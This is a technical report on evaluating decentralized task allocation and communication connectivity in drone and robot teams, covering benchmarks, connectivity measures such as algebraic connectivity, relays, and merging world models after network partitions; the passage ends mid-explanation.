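Out-of-date information can still cause a conflict, even when no bid is lost. Suppose aircraft 1 is 4 kilometers from target X and 5 from target Y, and its records show aircraft 2 at 6 kilometers from X and 8 from Y. The shortest plan sends aircraft 1 to Y and aircraft 2 to X, for a total of 11 kilometers instead of 12. But aircraft 2 has moved and is now 7 kilometers from X and 5 from Y. It calculates that it should go to Y and aircraft 1 to X, for a total of 9 kilometers. Both aircraft fly to Y, and neither visits X.

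### What to count

A useful set of scores covers whether the team did the work, how much effort it wasted, and how it shared the load.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Completion rate | Share of tasks that at least one aircraft completed |
| Duplicate visits | Visits to a target after its first completion |
| Unassigned tasks | Unfinished tasks that are in no aircraft's plan |
| MinSum | Total travel of the whole team |
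| MinMax | Travel of the aircraft that travels farthest |
| Workload concentration | Gini coefficient of tasks completed per aircraft: 0 if all do equally many, higher if a few do most of them |
| Messages sent | Number of messages, preferably with their size, per unit of travel |
| Cost relative to full links | Percentage increase over the same scenario with every link working |

To find unassigned tasks, testers have to combine the plans recorded on every aircraft, because each plan may list another aircraft as the task's owner. A task can also lack an owner for a few seconds while bids settle, so how long it stays unassigned is more informative than a count of unassigned tasks at one moment.

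One score isn't enough, as an example with four aircraft and six targets shows. Each visit takes five minutes, including the flight. If all four aircraft can communicate, two of them visit two targets each and the other two visit one each. If the team splits into two pairs that can't communicate with each other, each pair assumes the other is lost and visits all six targets.

| | Full links | Two separated pairs |
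|---|---|---|
| Targets completed | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Total visits | 6 | 12 |
| Duplicate visits | 0 | 6 |
| Total flying time | 30 aircraft-minutes | 60 aircraft-minutes |
| Longest flying time | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Gini coefficient of all visits | 0.17 | 0 |

The connected team makes six visits and the separated pairs make 12, half of them redundant. The completion rate is the same in both cases, so reporting only that score would hide the redundant visits. Total flying time doubles, but the longest flight grows by only half, because the connected team could not divide six visits equally among four aircraft. The Gini coefficient improves, since every aircraft in the separated pairs makes three visits. Lott and Honary avoid this misleading improvement by counting only the first completion of each target. If one pair always arrives before the other, its two aircraft get credit for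 three targets each and the others for none, and the coefficient is 0.5.

The number of duplicates also depends on when testers stop counting. Suppose the targets lie in a row and the pairs start from opposite ends. After ten minutes, each aircraft has made two visits, and the team has covered all six targets in eight visits, two of them redundant. Neither pair has a record of the other's work, so both continue, making four more redundant visits in total. Lott and Honary's simulator ends a run as soon as every target has had one visit, so its counts leave out any later duplicates. In a flight test, testers should keep counting until the aircraft themselves stop.

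### Six allocators on 25 link conditions

In their September 2026 benchmark, Lott and Honary ran six allocation methods on the same 500 scenarios under each of the 25 link conditions described earlier. Four simulated robots had to visit ten known targets on a 19-by-19 grid. Four of the methods were ACBBA, PI, HIPC and a form of Hungarian matching. The other two were CBAA, in which each robot bids for one task at a time, and a genetic algorithm, in which each robot keeps a set of complete team plans, improves them by mixing and altering them, and shares parts of the best one.

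The first three columns of results are averages over the 24 conditions with poor links. The last column comes from a separate test of 100 scenarios at 50% independent loss, in which the robots planned but did not move.

| Method | Longest route (steps) | Total travel (steps) | Messages per step | Complete plans / stable plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBAA | 26.0 | 96.4 | 5.2 | Not tested |
| ACBBA | 26.9 | 95.7 | 3.7 | 35 / 9 |
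| PI | 29.1 | 105.9 | 2.5 | 18 / 3 |
| HIPC | 25.1 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 100 / 100 |
| Hungarian matching | 24.8 | 90.0 | 2.1 | 100 / 100 |
| Genetic algorithm | 24.5 | 67.2 | 3.4 | 5 / 4 |

The best method depends on the mission. Hungarian matching suits a mission that has to finish quickly, because its longest route was within 0.3 steps of the best result. But it needed 34% more total travel than HIPC, which would matter more if battery power were limited. HIPC saved travel by giving several nearby targets to one robot. Its Gini coefficient was 0.49 with settings meant to reduce total travel and 0.27 with settings meant to shorten the longest route.

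Duplicate visits help explain the differences in total travel. With the settings used for total travel, the genetic algorithm averaged 1.15 duplicates per mission, HIPC 1.28 and PI 3.41. With ten targets, about one visit in ten was redundant for the genetic algorithm and one in four for PI.

Testers can be misled if they look only at how much a method's performance drops relative to full links, because a method that already does badly with full links may not get much worse. PI's longest route grew comparatively little as the links got worse, but it was still the longest of the six in every condition.

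In the planning test, a plan counted as complete if every target appeared in exactly one robot's route. It counted as stable if it stayed the same for three checks in a row and then for ten more rounds. Even with perfect links, PI produced 97 complete plans but only 70 stable ones. Stopping the test at the first complete plan would have missed the robots that kept trading tasks. Under the same conditions, ACBBA produced 98 stable plans out of 100. It may have fallen short of 100 partly because its bids in the benchmark depend on added distance, which can violate diminishing marginal gain.

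Hungarian matching and HIPC both scored perfectly at 50% message loss, but HIPC's score is stronger evidence of tolerance to message loss. Hungarian matching sent no allocation messages in the planning test, and every robot started with the same complete information, so message loss could not affect it. HIPC exchanged messages, and its 100 stable plans support a success rate of at least 97% under those conditions.

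The genetic algorithm shows the opposite pattern. It produced some of the best routes in moving missions but almost no stable plans at 50% loss. This is probably partly because the planning test sent each full plan in pieces, and a robot could use a plan only if it received every piece. At 50% loss, a plan sent in four pieces would arrive complete only about 6% of the time. In the moving missions, robots shared only the routes that had changed and could correct mistakes as they went. Testers should therefore score moving runs to predict how a mission will go, and use planning tests to learn why a method fails.

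### Settings chosen on good links

The number of tasks an aircraft should claim in advance depends on its communication links. In their study of bundle lengths, Lott and Honary found that when every message arrived, raising the limit from one task to 12 cut total travel by 19% for ACBBA, 23% for PI and 32% for HIPC. A robot that can claim several neighboring targets at once can visit them on one efficient route. But a few robots then take most of the tasks, and the longest route grew by 46%, 94% and 68%, respectively.

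With 25% independent message loss, the task limit that minimized total travel fell from 12 to two for ACBBA, the method mentioned earlier, and PI's best limit fell in the same way. With full links, raising ACBBA's limit from one to 12 cut total travel from about 81 steps to 66. With the poor links, the same change increased it from about 97 to 108, and a limit of two gave about 94. Lott and Honary suggest that lost messages leave more out-of-date claims unresolved when bundles are long. A robot that has claimed ten targets, for example, can be in conflict over all ten.

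On the poor links, keeping the limit of 12 instead of two increased total travel by 14.4% for ACBBA and 7.2% for PI. It also made the longest route 30% longer for ACBBA and 42% longer for PI. HIPC still did best with long bundles, perhaps because each robot can work out part of its teammates' plans without their messages. The same pattern appeared with five targets and with 20, though those checks used only 25 scenarios each.

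A test team that tunes software on good links can therefore make a method look less robust than it is. Setting the limit permanently to two isn't clearly better, because it would lengthen routes when links are good. For ACBBA with full links, total travel is 23% higher with a limit of one than with a limit of 12, and a limit of two would remove only part of that increase. The better choice depends on how much of the mission the aircraft will spend on poor links. The aircraft could also shorten their bundles when they measure heavy message loss, but testers would then have to check what happens when only some of them have switched.

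The bundle study may also explain part of PI's poor result in the benchmark. Lott and Honary chose each method's limit by averaging its results with full links and at 25% loss, then used that compromise limit in every condition. For total travel, this gave PI a limit of five, although two was better at 25% loss.

### Sending messages only when something changes

Sending fewer messages reduces congestion, but it may make each lost message more harmful. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Aznar, Pujol and Díez, 2026) tested this with 20 simulated robots rescuing victims in an area that held 100 at a time. Each victim needed a robot with the right equipment and disappeared after 100 seconds.

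In their event-triggered method, a robot starts an exchange of bids in four cases:

- it has made a new plan;
- its bid for its main task has changed significantly;
- it could clearly outbid the current owner of a valuable task;
- too much time has passed since its last exchange.

The maximum wait adapts to the level of conflict, getting shorter when a robot loses many tasks to others and longer when it loses few. The table gives totals over 50 trials of 3,000 seconds.

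| Method | Rescues, no loss | Messages, no loss | Rescues, 30% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-triggered CBBA | 31,800 | 27,853 | 32,287 |
| CBBA every 100 seconds | 32,807 | 81,153 | 31,932 |
| CBBA in clusters | 21,856 | 104,535 | 22,348 |
| CBBA when plans change | 21,756 | 271,415 | – |
| No communication | 21,725 | 0 | – |

With no message loss, the event-triggered robots sent about a third as many messages as those that exchanged bids every 100 seconds, and the difference in rescues was not statistically significant. The event-triggered robots rescued slightly more victims at 30% loss than at no loss. Since losing messages is unlikely to help, the increase is probably due to chance, and the loss had little or no measurable effect.

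That could mean the method is robust, or that the mission doesn't depend much on messages. Some results suggest the second. The periodic method did very well even though it exchanged bids only about once in a victim's lifetime, and the robots that sent the most messages rescued hardly more victims than those that sent none. The arena was 64 meters across and the radios reached 57 meters, so nearly all the robots could communicate directly and the team was unlikely to split.

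The comparison with robots that had no communication is also confounded, because the robots using CBBA received each victim's equipment requirement before bidding, whereas the silent robots had to fly up to a victim and inspect it. The experiments lack a run of the event-triggered method with every message blocked and everything else unchanged. If rescues stayed near 32,000 in that run, messages would have contributed almost nothing. If they fell to about 22,000, communication would account for about 10,000 rescues, and the method would have kept that benefit at 30% loss.

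Aznar and colleagues warn that the method is relatively sensitive to heavy message loss because it sends fewer, more important messages. Their message counts come from runs without loss, so the saving could differ at 30% loss. Failed actions did more damage than lost messages. When half of all movements, inspections and rescues failed, the event-triggered robots rescued 28,623 victims, compared with 9,763 for the robots that used CBBA when plans changed. Testers should log failed actions separately from lost messages, or they may blame the radios for a mechanical problem.

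### From a grid to a flight

Real aircraft differ from these simulated robots in ways that could change the scores. In Lott and Honary's grid, every robot has an exact position, all robots are identical, and there is no wind. An aircraft that turns slowly may take longer to reach a nearby target than a distant one straight ahead. If bids use straight-line distance, the wrong aircraft may win even with perfect communication.

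The number of duplicates also depends on how robots report finished work. In the benchmark, a robot removes a target from its list when a teammate's position report places that teammate at the target. If the report is lost, the robot may go there too. Real software could include a list of finished targets in every status message. At 25% independent loss, a teammate would miss ten of these messages in a row only about once in a million tries. The benchmark may therefore overstate the duplicates caused by random loss, but repeating the list would not help during a partition.

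Flight tests are more likely to confirm the large differences than the small ones. HIPC needed 37% less total travel than PI. If the two methods were equally good, HIPC would travel less in all five of five paired flights only about 3% of the time. The genetic algorithm's longest route was just 1.2% shorter than that of Hungarian matching. If the difference within each pair of flights typically varied by 10 percentage points, testers would need about 270 pairs to reduce the margin of error to 1.2 points. Computing time or message traffic would be a better basis for choosing between those two methods.

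Lott and Honary (2026) tested computing time on real hardware. In *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, they ran four of the allocation methods on an Nvidia Jetson computer and on small robot control boards. The robots moved only in simulation, but each had to wait as long as the real processor took to decide. The study released most of the 50 tasks during the mission instead of giving the robots a complete list at the start.

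On the Jetson, 60 of 3,000 missions failed to finish. Of these, 59 used ACBBA and stopped making progress, about 8% of all ACBBA missions. When Lott and Honary repeated all 3,000 missions with decisions that took no time, every mission finished, so a simulation that ignores computing time would not have shown these failures.

The best settings also depended on the processor. In four matched HIPC scenarios, making robots wait until four new tasks had accumulated before planning again cut the average time from a task's release to its completion by 39% on the small boards, but increased it by 28% on the faster Jetson. These scenarios were picked out from the results, so they are weak evidence for the exact figures, but they are a good reason to tune the software on the computer the drones will carry.

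All messages in these hardware runs arrived after 40 milliseconds, so the study does not cover poor links. The bench tests described earlier used real mesh radios, and Heron Systems demonstrated its auction with real vehicles in the OFFSET program, but neither compared allocation methods in flight under controlled message loss. Lott and Honary cite hardware-based studies in which poor communication materially affected allocation, and they name physical robots as a next step for their benchmark.

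A small flight test could fill part of this gap. Six aircraft could fly the same 20 scenarios with HIPC and ACBBA, using each algorithm once with full links and once with messages dropped on a fixed schedule, for 80 flights in all. Each aircraft would record its bundle, every bid it sent or received, and how long it took to decide. When two aircraft arrived at the same target, testers could use these records to trace the duplication to a lost bid, an outdated position or a slow processor.

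## Measuring whether the group stays together and connected

When two aircraft fly to the same target, testers need to know whether the two could exchange messages at the time. That depends on network connectivity, meaning which aircraft can get messages to which others, directly or through teammates. A map of their positions shows only physical cohesion, meaning how closely the aircraft keep together and how similarly they move.

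A team can stay together without staying connected, and vice versa. Suppose six aircraft fly 50 meters apart along a route loaded before takeoff, and a jammer blocks all their receivers. They hold their formation perfectly but can't communicate. Now suppose the same six are spread over ten kilometers of a valley, at two-kilometer intervals and flying in different directions. If each is in radio contact with the next, a message from the first aircraft can still reach the last.

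### Spacing, stragglers and shared heading

Testers can measure spacing by recording the distance from each aircraft to its nearest teammate. If five aircraft are 50 meters from their nearest teammate and a sixth is 2,000 meters away, the average is 375 meters, even though no aircraft is near that distance. The median (50 meters) and the largest value (2,000 meters) together show a tight group with one straggler. This measure would miss two stragglers flying side by side, because each is close to the other, so testers should also record each aircraft's distance from the center of the group.

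To measure shared heading, *Closing the Gap in Swarm Robotics Simulations* (2018) uses a score that is close to 1 when all robots point the same way and close to 0 when they don't. *SwarmLab* (Soria, Schiano and Floreano, 2020) instead averages the cosine of the angle between every two aircraft's directions of flight. If three aircraft fly east and three fly west, their score is −0.2, which would be a concern in formation flight but reasonable in a search.

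A flocking algorithm that aligns drones' headings better can keep the group less connected. Soria and colleagues simulated 25 drones crossing a field of obstacles under two flocking algorithms. Among the obstacles, one algorithm kept the headings better aligned, while the other kept the drones slightly better connected. In open space, each algorithm did better on the other measure.

Outdoors, a communication problem may first appear as a spacing problem. *Aerial Robots Persistent Monitoring and Target Detection* (2025) reports field flights with 7 and 11 drones that had to keep the distance between neighbors above a minimum for safety and below a maximum so that no target could slip through. The drones sent each other their positions over Wi-Fi. When those messages arrived very late, one drone stopped moving, which a tester with only the flight paths might have blamed on the motors. The drone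 recovered a few seconds later when new positions reached it.

### Algebraic connectivity

A link graph has a point for each aircraft and a line between every two that can exchange messages directly. The same information fits in a table of numbers called the Laplacian matrix, with one row and one column per aircraft. Each aircraft's number of links goes on the diagonal, and a −1 marks each pair with a link. For four aircraft in a chain, the matrix is:

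```
 1  -1   0   0
-1   2  -1   0
 0  -1   2  -1
 0   0  -1   1
```

Every row of the team's Laplacian matrix adds up to zero, so the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is always zero. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is the algebraic connectivity. It is zero when the team is partitioned and rises as the team becomes harder to split.

λ₂ can also be understood without solving for eigenvalues. Each aircraft gets a number, and the numbers must add up to zero without all being zero. λ₂ is the smallest possible ratio of the sum of the squared differences across the links to the sum of the squared numbers. For the chain, the numbers that give the smallest ratio are about 2.4, 1, −1 and −2.4. The differences are 1.4, 2 and 1.4, so the ratio is 7.92/13.52 ≈ 0.59.

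If the middle link breaks, the numbers 1, 1, −1 and −1 give zero, because no remaining link joins aircraft with different numbers. In a ring, the same numbers differ by 2 across two links, so the result is 8/4 = 2. If all four aircraft are linked to one another, the numbers differ by 2 across four links, so the result is 16/4 = 4.

| Four aircraft | Links | λ₂ | λ₂ divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
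| Chain broken in the middle | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain | 3 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Star (three aircraft linked only to a fourth) | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Ring | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| All linked | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The star scores higher than the chain with the same number of links because a message needs at most two hops, but losing the aircraft in the middle would isolate the other three. If λ₂ is above 1, losing any one aircraft can't split the rest. A team with a lower λ₂ may also survive any single loss. A ring of ten aircraft does, though it scores only 0.38. Soria and colleagues divide λ₂ by the number of aircraft, which gives every fully linked team a score of 1, but the scores of a ring of four and a ring of ten still aren't comparable.

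The standard calculation of λ₂ assumes that every link works in both directions, so testers have to decide how to count one-way links. In the earlier jamming example, three aircraft flew in a line and messages traveled only away from the jammer. There, λ₂ is 1 if testers count a link wherever a message gets through in either direction, and 0 if they require both. Requiring both is safer for a team that negotiates its tasks, since a bid is of little use without a reply.

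Some missions need only two particular points connected. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) scores a simulated rescue swarm on its chain of relays between a base and a target. The score is zero whenever the base and target aren't connected, however well the robots are linked to each other. The paper also measures how long the swarm takes to complete the chain.

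### Groups and gaps

λ₂ is zero both when a team has lost one straggler and when it has split in half. Soria and colleagues have a separate score for the number of groups, which is 1 for a single group and falls to 0 when every aircraft is alone, but it doesn't account for the groups' sizes. *Survivable Networks via UAV Swarms Guided by Decentralized Real-Time Evolutionary Computation* (2019) illustrates this with a network of 100 nodes, where two groups might have 50 members each or 95 and 5.

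Garcia Cegarra and colleagues use the average number of communication partners per drone. The table compares these measures for six aircraft and counts only direct partners.

| Six aircraft | Groups | Score for number of groups | Pairs that can exchange messages | Average direct partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 15 of 15 | 2 |
| Two groups of three, all linked within each | 2 | 0.8 | 6 of 15 | 2 |
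| Five all linked, one alone | 2 | 0.8 | 10 of 15 | 3.3 |

The ring and the two groups of three have the same average number of partners per drone, although the ring is fully linked and the two groups can't communicate with each other. The team with a straggler has the highest average. The share of pairs that can exchange messages, directly or through teammates, differs in all three cases and is probably the best single measure for a partitioned team.

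The share of flight time that a team stays connected is easy to report, but it doesn't show how long the gaps last. A team connected for 90% of a 40-minute mission could have one four-minute gap or 24 ten-second gaps. The short gaps might only delay a few bids, while the long one might make each group assume that the other has crashed. The longest gap therefore belongs in the report too.

Testers should measure how long each pair of aircraft goes without exchanging a message. If the six-aircraft search across the ridge lasts 35 minutes, the team is connected for 63% of it, and aircraft 1 and aircraft 6 go 13 minutes without exchanging a message. Measuring only the longest time any aircraft spent without a partner would miss this gap, because no aircraft is ever alone and the result would be zero.

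Tests can directly measure how gaps in communication affect the mission. *DORA*, whose drones carry different detectors, measures the time from when any drone first observes an object to when a drone with the right detector identifies it. A long gap doesn't add to this delay if no drone saw anything during the gap.

### Messages that arrive without a connected team

A team can get messages to all its members even if they are never all connected at the same time. Suppose aircraft 1 and 3 are too far apart to communicate, and aircraft 2 flies a loop between them. Aircraft 2 is briefly in range of aircraft 1 at minutes 0, 4 and 8, and of aircraft 3 at minutes 1, 5 and 9. The algebraic connectivity is zero throughout, but if aircraft 2 stores and forwards messages, every message arrives within seven minutes. The longest delay is for a message that aircraft 3 generates just after minute 1, which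 aircraft 2 collects at minute 5 and delivers to aircraft 1 at minute 8.

The longest delay from aircraft 1 to aircraft 3 is only five minutes. If a message is useless after five minutes, aircraft 1 can always reach aircraft 3 in time, but aircraft 3 can reach aircraft 1 only half the time. *Designing sparse temporal graphs satisfying connectivity requirements* (2026) uses "snapshot" for the graph at one instant and "journey" for a sequence of links that a message can follow in time order. A tester who looks only at snapshots would miss every journey in this example.

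*Temporal Reachability Graphs* (Whitbeck, Dias de Amorim and colleagues, 2012) computes journeys from a list of when each link came up and went down. The tester chooses a time limit and the time a message needs for one hop. For each moment, the method draws an arrow from one participant to another if a message sent then could arrive within the limit.

They applied it to 62 Bluetooth sensors carried by rollerbladers on a three-hour tour. With a limit of one minute, the graph kept switching between full connection and states in which many pairs could communicate in only one direction. When the front of the tour pulled ahead, organizers who stopped at the roadside could carry messages to the back, but no one carried messages forward. With a limit of three minutes, everyone could reach everyone for the entire tour. A drone test team could use the same calculation to choose how long its software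 should wait before giving up on another drone.

The calculation gives the best result possible with perfect message-passing software, and that result depends on message size. At one megabit per second, a two-second contact is more than enough to send a list of searched cells but too short for a one-megabyte photograph, which takes eight seconds.

### From flight logs to a graph

All these measures start from the onboard logs of messages sent and received:

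1. Correct the clocks, then match the serial number of each message in the sender's log with the receivers' logs.
2. For each second of the flight, count a one-way link as working if the receiver got at least one message from the sender within a chosen window.
3. Join two aircraft in the graph if the links in both directions work.
4. Compute the groups and λ₂ for each second, and trace journeys with the one-way links.

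The length of the window strongly affects the result. Suppose four aircraft fly in a steady chain with six one-way links. Each aircraft sends one status message a second, and every link independently loses 25% of its messages. With a one-second window, all six links appear to work only 18% of the time, so the chain seems to break constantly. With a three-second window, all six appear to work 91% of the time, and with a seven-second window, almost always.

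Northrop Grumman's display in the OFFSET program treated contact as lost after seven seconds without a status message, according to Taranta and colleagues. A window that long misses shorter outages, so testers should try several windows and report the one they used. They also need the sender's log to distinguish a failed link from one on which nothing was sent.

Researchers often assume that two aircraft are linked whenever they are within a set distance, instead of using the logs. *CC-OPI* does this in its main simulations, which set the limit at 250 meters and assume no messages are lost within it. McManus, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize such idealized links in *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs*. On a real drone, vibration makes the radio's performance fluctuate, and wind shifts even a hovering aircraft.

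A graph drawn from the distances between aircraft will usually overstate connectivity. If the distance limit is where half the messages get through, four aircraft spaced at that limit form an unbroken chain on the graph, but the chance that messages cross every link in both directions in a given second is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Testers can draw a second graph from the messages received on the same flight and count the seconds in which only the distance graph shows a connected team.

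*Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026) is a good model for recording connectivity. The experimenters flew a drone away from a 5G base station and mesh radios until some links dropped, and logged when each packet reached the receiver.

### Motion limits, relays and meetings

Some drone teams keep their links by restricting where the aircraft may fly. The control software predicts λ₂ after each proposed movement and changes the command if λ₂ would fall too close to zero. In *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025), five small drones stayed connected this way in an indoor flight, and correcting each command took one to two milliseconds. *Connectivity Maintenance and Recovery for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2025) reports that eight small drones crossed a cluttered 10-by-6-meter space while staying connected "when feasible."

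In both experiments, a motion-capture system tracked the drones, and one ground computer sent all the commands by radio. The flights are good evidence that the motion rules work when the positions are accurate. They provide little evidence about whether drones could apply the rules when messages from teammates are late or missing, which is when the drones would need the rules most.

Restricting drones' motion to keep them connected reduces the area they can cover. *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection* (2026) simulates drones that collect data from scattered groups of sensors. When the planner rewarded connectivity, the swarm moved inward, farther from the sensors, and kept an average λ₂ of 2.88 in one widely spaced layout. Without the reward, the swarm drifted toward the minimum permitted connectivity, and at some points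 the planner found no permitted move, so the swarm held its position. A test should therefore measure the time aircraft spend waiting as well as the area they give up.

Relay vehicles let the others go farther. In OFFSET, the company SoarTech developed software for ground robots searching inside a building. Taranta and colleagues describe how the software chose some robots as relays during the search and placed them where they could pass data out of the building to the rest of the swarm. The searching robots also shared their maps over this network. SoarTech demonstrated the software in December 2019 at the program's third field experiment, which DARPA's *OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid* (2020) covers.

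Taranta and colleagues give no figures for the relays' performance. In April 2020, DARPA (2020) still listed maintaining a swarm's communications indoors among the tactics its contractors proposed to work on, so the demonstration had evidently not settled the question.

A relay can't search while it holds its place. Suppose ten robots search 70 rooms at one minute per room. If all ten search, they finish in seven minutes, but the commander hears nothing until they come out, say at minute 9. If three serve as relays, the other seven need ten minutes, but the commander hears about each room as soon as a robot has searched it, after 5.5 minutes on average. The relays are worth having if the robots are looking for an injured person, but if the commander needs a complete map, using relays delays it by a minute.

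In the ridge search, an aircraft stationed over the ridge as a relay would have kept the two groups in contact. The other five aircraft would have needed at least 25 minutes, instead of 20, to search the 24 cells. The relay would have avoided the 18 aircraft-minutes of needless flying after minute 20, and the report of the first truck sighting would have reached the group across the ridge at once instead of ten minutes later.

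Fixed relays don't take a robot away from the search, but they take time to install. *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (2025) mentions having to carry relay radios to well-chosen places and set separate frequencies. It also recommends software that can bring a robot back into radio range after a period alone, since robots will eventually go out of range.

Planned meetings let vehicles work out of contact and exchange results at an agreed place. *Collaborative Exploration with a Marsupial Ground-Aerial Robot Team through Task-Driven Map Compression* (2025) tested this in a multi-story university building. A ground robot carried a drone until an obstacle blocked its way, then launched the drone. The two explored separately, shared compressed map data when in range, and chose their next meeting point while they could still communicate. Each robot's data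 rate was under 0.3 kilobytes per second, so even a brief or poor link could carry the maps.

If each group in the ridge search had sent one aircraft to the ridge, three minutes out and three back, the meeting would have taken 12 aircraft-minutes, enough to search about two cells. That is less than a permanent relay would take, but the groups can share news only when they meet, and a late aircraft keeps the other waiting. Testers should record waiting time and missed meetings.

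A team can also stay connected without scheduled meetings. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025) uses a drone that seeks out ground robots and carries their data, so the ground robots never have to change their routes to stay in contact.

### When staying connected defeats the mission

*CC-OPI* argues against permanent connectivity because it shrinks the area a rescue team can cover and turns capable aircraft into relays. Its simulations give this argument some support. With ten drones, 30 tasks and a radio range of 250 meters, each broadcast reached only 0.25 receivers on average. The drones still completed 79% of the tasks they could have reached in time, compared with 84% for the Performance Impact method on a network where every drone could always communicate with every other.

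The drones also didn't have to stay close together to use that network. A real team that had to keep its links within 250 meters might well have completed fewer tasks than the disconnected one. But every drone in the simulation had the full list of tasks from the start, so the drones had less information to share than a team searching for unknown targets would. The disconnected drones also flew farther, covering 105 kilometers in total compared with 58 for the connected ones.

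According to *Communication-aware planning for robot teams deployment* (2025), robots cover the most ground soonest by spreading out when the goals are far apart and the robots don't all need to communicate. The paper also describes the opposite extreme, in which one robot carries out the mission and all the others act as relays so that a human can monitor it. This may be the right use of a team if the rules require a person to approve each action, but it wastes robots if the operator set adequate limits before takeoff. *Fast and scalable multi-robot deployment planning under connectivity constraints* (2025) describes a compromise, in which robots form a chain of relays to deliver their results but move freely between deliveries.

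A strict connectivity rule can also override the operator's commands. In *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a person steers the leader of a simulated team. The software limits the strength of the steering so that the force holding the team together can always overcome it. If the operator tried to send the leader after a truck beyond radio range, the leader would stop short. Testers should log every command that the rule weakened or blocked, because a perfect connectivity score would not show that the team had lost the truck.

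The fairest test reports how well the team stayed connected together with the time and distance it needed to finish its task. *Dispersive Tree Agreements for Multi-Robot Coordination* (2026) reports the share of time that a simulated team of four robots was connected, the time the last robot reached its target, and the total distance traveled. A team that took longer than 200 seconds failed, however well connected it was. Both planners kept the team connected throughout, except that one lost connection 2% of the time in a forest because its map differed from the actual obstacles.

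Testers could fly a drone team through the same scenarios with the connectivity rule on and off, first with working links and then with a jammer. A rule based on distance wouldn't respond to the jammer, but one based on received messages might draw the whole team into a tight cluster that still couldn't communicate, stopping the search with no benefit.

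## Testing what happens when separated groups reconnect with different pictures of the world

Two groups that come back into radio range can reconnect within seconds, but their world models may still contradict each other. The aircraft then have to choose which entries to keep while in flight, and perhaps while acting on a wrong one.

### How the pictures drift apart

In the ridge search, missed completion reports leave the two groups disagreeing about 12 of the 24 cells just before they meet, and each group also has a truck sighting the other lacks.

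Other entries become wrong because they are old. A truck driving at 10 meters per second can be up to 7.8 kilometers from its recorded position after a 13-minute separation. If the software doesn't increase the uncertainty of old positions, it may treat the recorded position as current and send an aircraft to an empty stretch of road.

The groups may also disagree about which aircraft are still flying. *Multi Robot Coordination in Highly Dynamic Environments* (2025) describes robots that each keep a model of what every teammate knows and update it by prediction when no messages arrive. Prediction keeps the record of a working teammate roughly current, but the model would still show a crashed teammate as flying. A rule that declares an aircraft lost after ten minutes of silence would wrongly remove one whose radio had failed but which was still flying. When the groups reconnect, one may list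 aircraft 5 as working while the other may have reassigned its tasks.

### Which entry wins

Designers of distributed databases face the same problem. During a partition, a database can either stop accepting changes until all copies agree or keep accepting them, in which case the copies may differ. *A Distributed Computing Framework for Satellite Swarms* (2026) uses the second approach to keep a swarm's services available. This approach requires a rule for merging changes made separately, as Preguiça (2018) explains in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*.

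| Merging rule | When the wrong entry wins |
|---|---|
| Latest time stamp | The clock behind the older entry runs fast |
| Highest version number | The group with the older information changed the entry more often |
| Highest confidence | A false sighting has a high confidence score |
| Keep every entry from both sides | One side's entry is false, and nothing can remove it |

Suppose aircraft 2 records a truck blocking the pass at minute 14, and aircraft 5 finds the pass clear at minute 16. If aircraft 2's clock is three minutes fast, its entry is stamped minute 17 and looks newer, so the whole team records the pass as blocked. Ordinary clock drift is too small to matter here. A cheap crystal that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses only 16 milliseconds in 13 minutes. A clock that was set wrongly or takes its time from spoofed GPS signals is a greater danger. Even with accurate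 clocks, software can make the same error if it stamps an entry with the time a message arrived instead of the time the aircraft saw the object.

Version numbers don't require clocks, but each one counts changes on a single aircraft, so comparing them doesn't show which of two aircraft made the latest change. If aircraft 2 updates its entry for the pass five times and aircraft 5 later updates its own once, aircraft 2's older entry is kept because its version number is higher.

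Conflict-free replicated data types are data structures with rules for merging copies. Copies that have received the same updates end up equivalent, even if the updates arrived in different orders, according to Almeida (2023) in *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*. Testers can check this on the ground by replaying one flight's updates to several computers in different random orders. Any difference between the final records is a fault. But a rule can bring every aircraft to the same wrong entry, and *SafarDB* (2026) notes that the guarantee sets no deadline for convergence. Flight tests therefore have to measure both how long the aircraft take to agree and whether the agreed record is true.

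### Merging two maps of one target

A group searching for a moving target may store a map of the probability that the target is in each cell, instead of a single estimated position. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (Abdelnaby, Honor and Leahy, 2026) simulates two or three searchers that exchange only these maps at each contact, because a full history of observations would take too much bandwidth. The simplest way to merge the maps is to average the probabilities, but one confident false sighting can distort the result.

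An alternative to plain averaging weights each searcher's probability for a cell by one plus the number of times that searcher has visited it. For example, suppose searcher 1 visits a cell once, gets a false detection and gives the cell a probability of 0.60, while searcher 2 has visited four times, found nothing and gives it 0.02. A plain average is 0.31. With weights of 2/7 and 5/7, the merged value is 0.19, before the software rescales the map so that all the cells add up to one. The rule suppresses a false detection only where another searcher has checked the cell. If searcher 2 had never visited but still gave the cell 0.02, the weights would be 2/3 and 1/3, and the merged value would rise to 0.41.

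With poor sensors (20% false detections and 30% misses), visit weighting raised the share of successful searches from 77% to 88% and cut the average search from 1,191 steps to 955. With better but still imperfect sensors, the two methods succeeded about equally often, though visit weighting was somewhat faster.

Under plain averaging, searchers with perfect sensors surprisingly succeeded less often (86% of the time) than searchers whose sensors made occasional errors (97%). A likely reason is that a perfect sensor's empty reading sets a cell's probability to exactly zero. The software updates probabilities by multiplication, so the searcher's own later observations can never raise that zero, even if the target moves into the cell. Testers should include a target that enters an area after a group has searched it.

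### Counting one report twice

The variance of an estimate is its average squared error. Suppose both groups have the same report of a parked truck's position along a road, with a variance of 4 square meters, or a typical error of 2 meters. When they reconnect, each receives the other's copy. The usual formula for combining two independent estimates adds the reciprocals of their variances:

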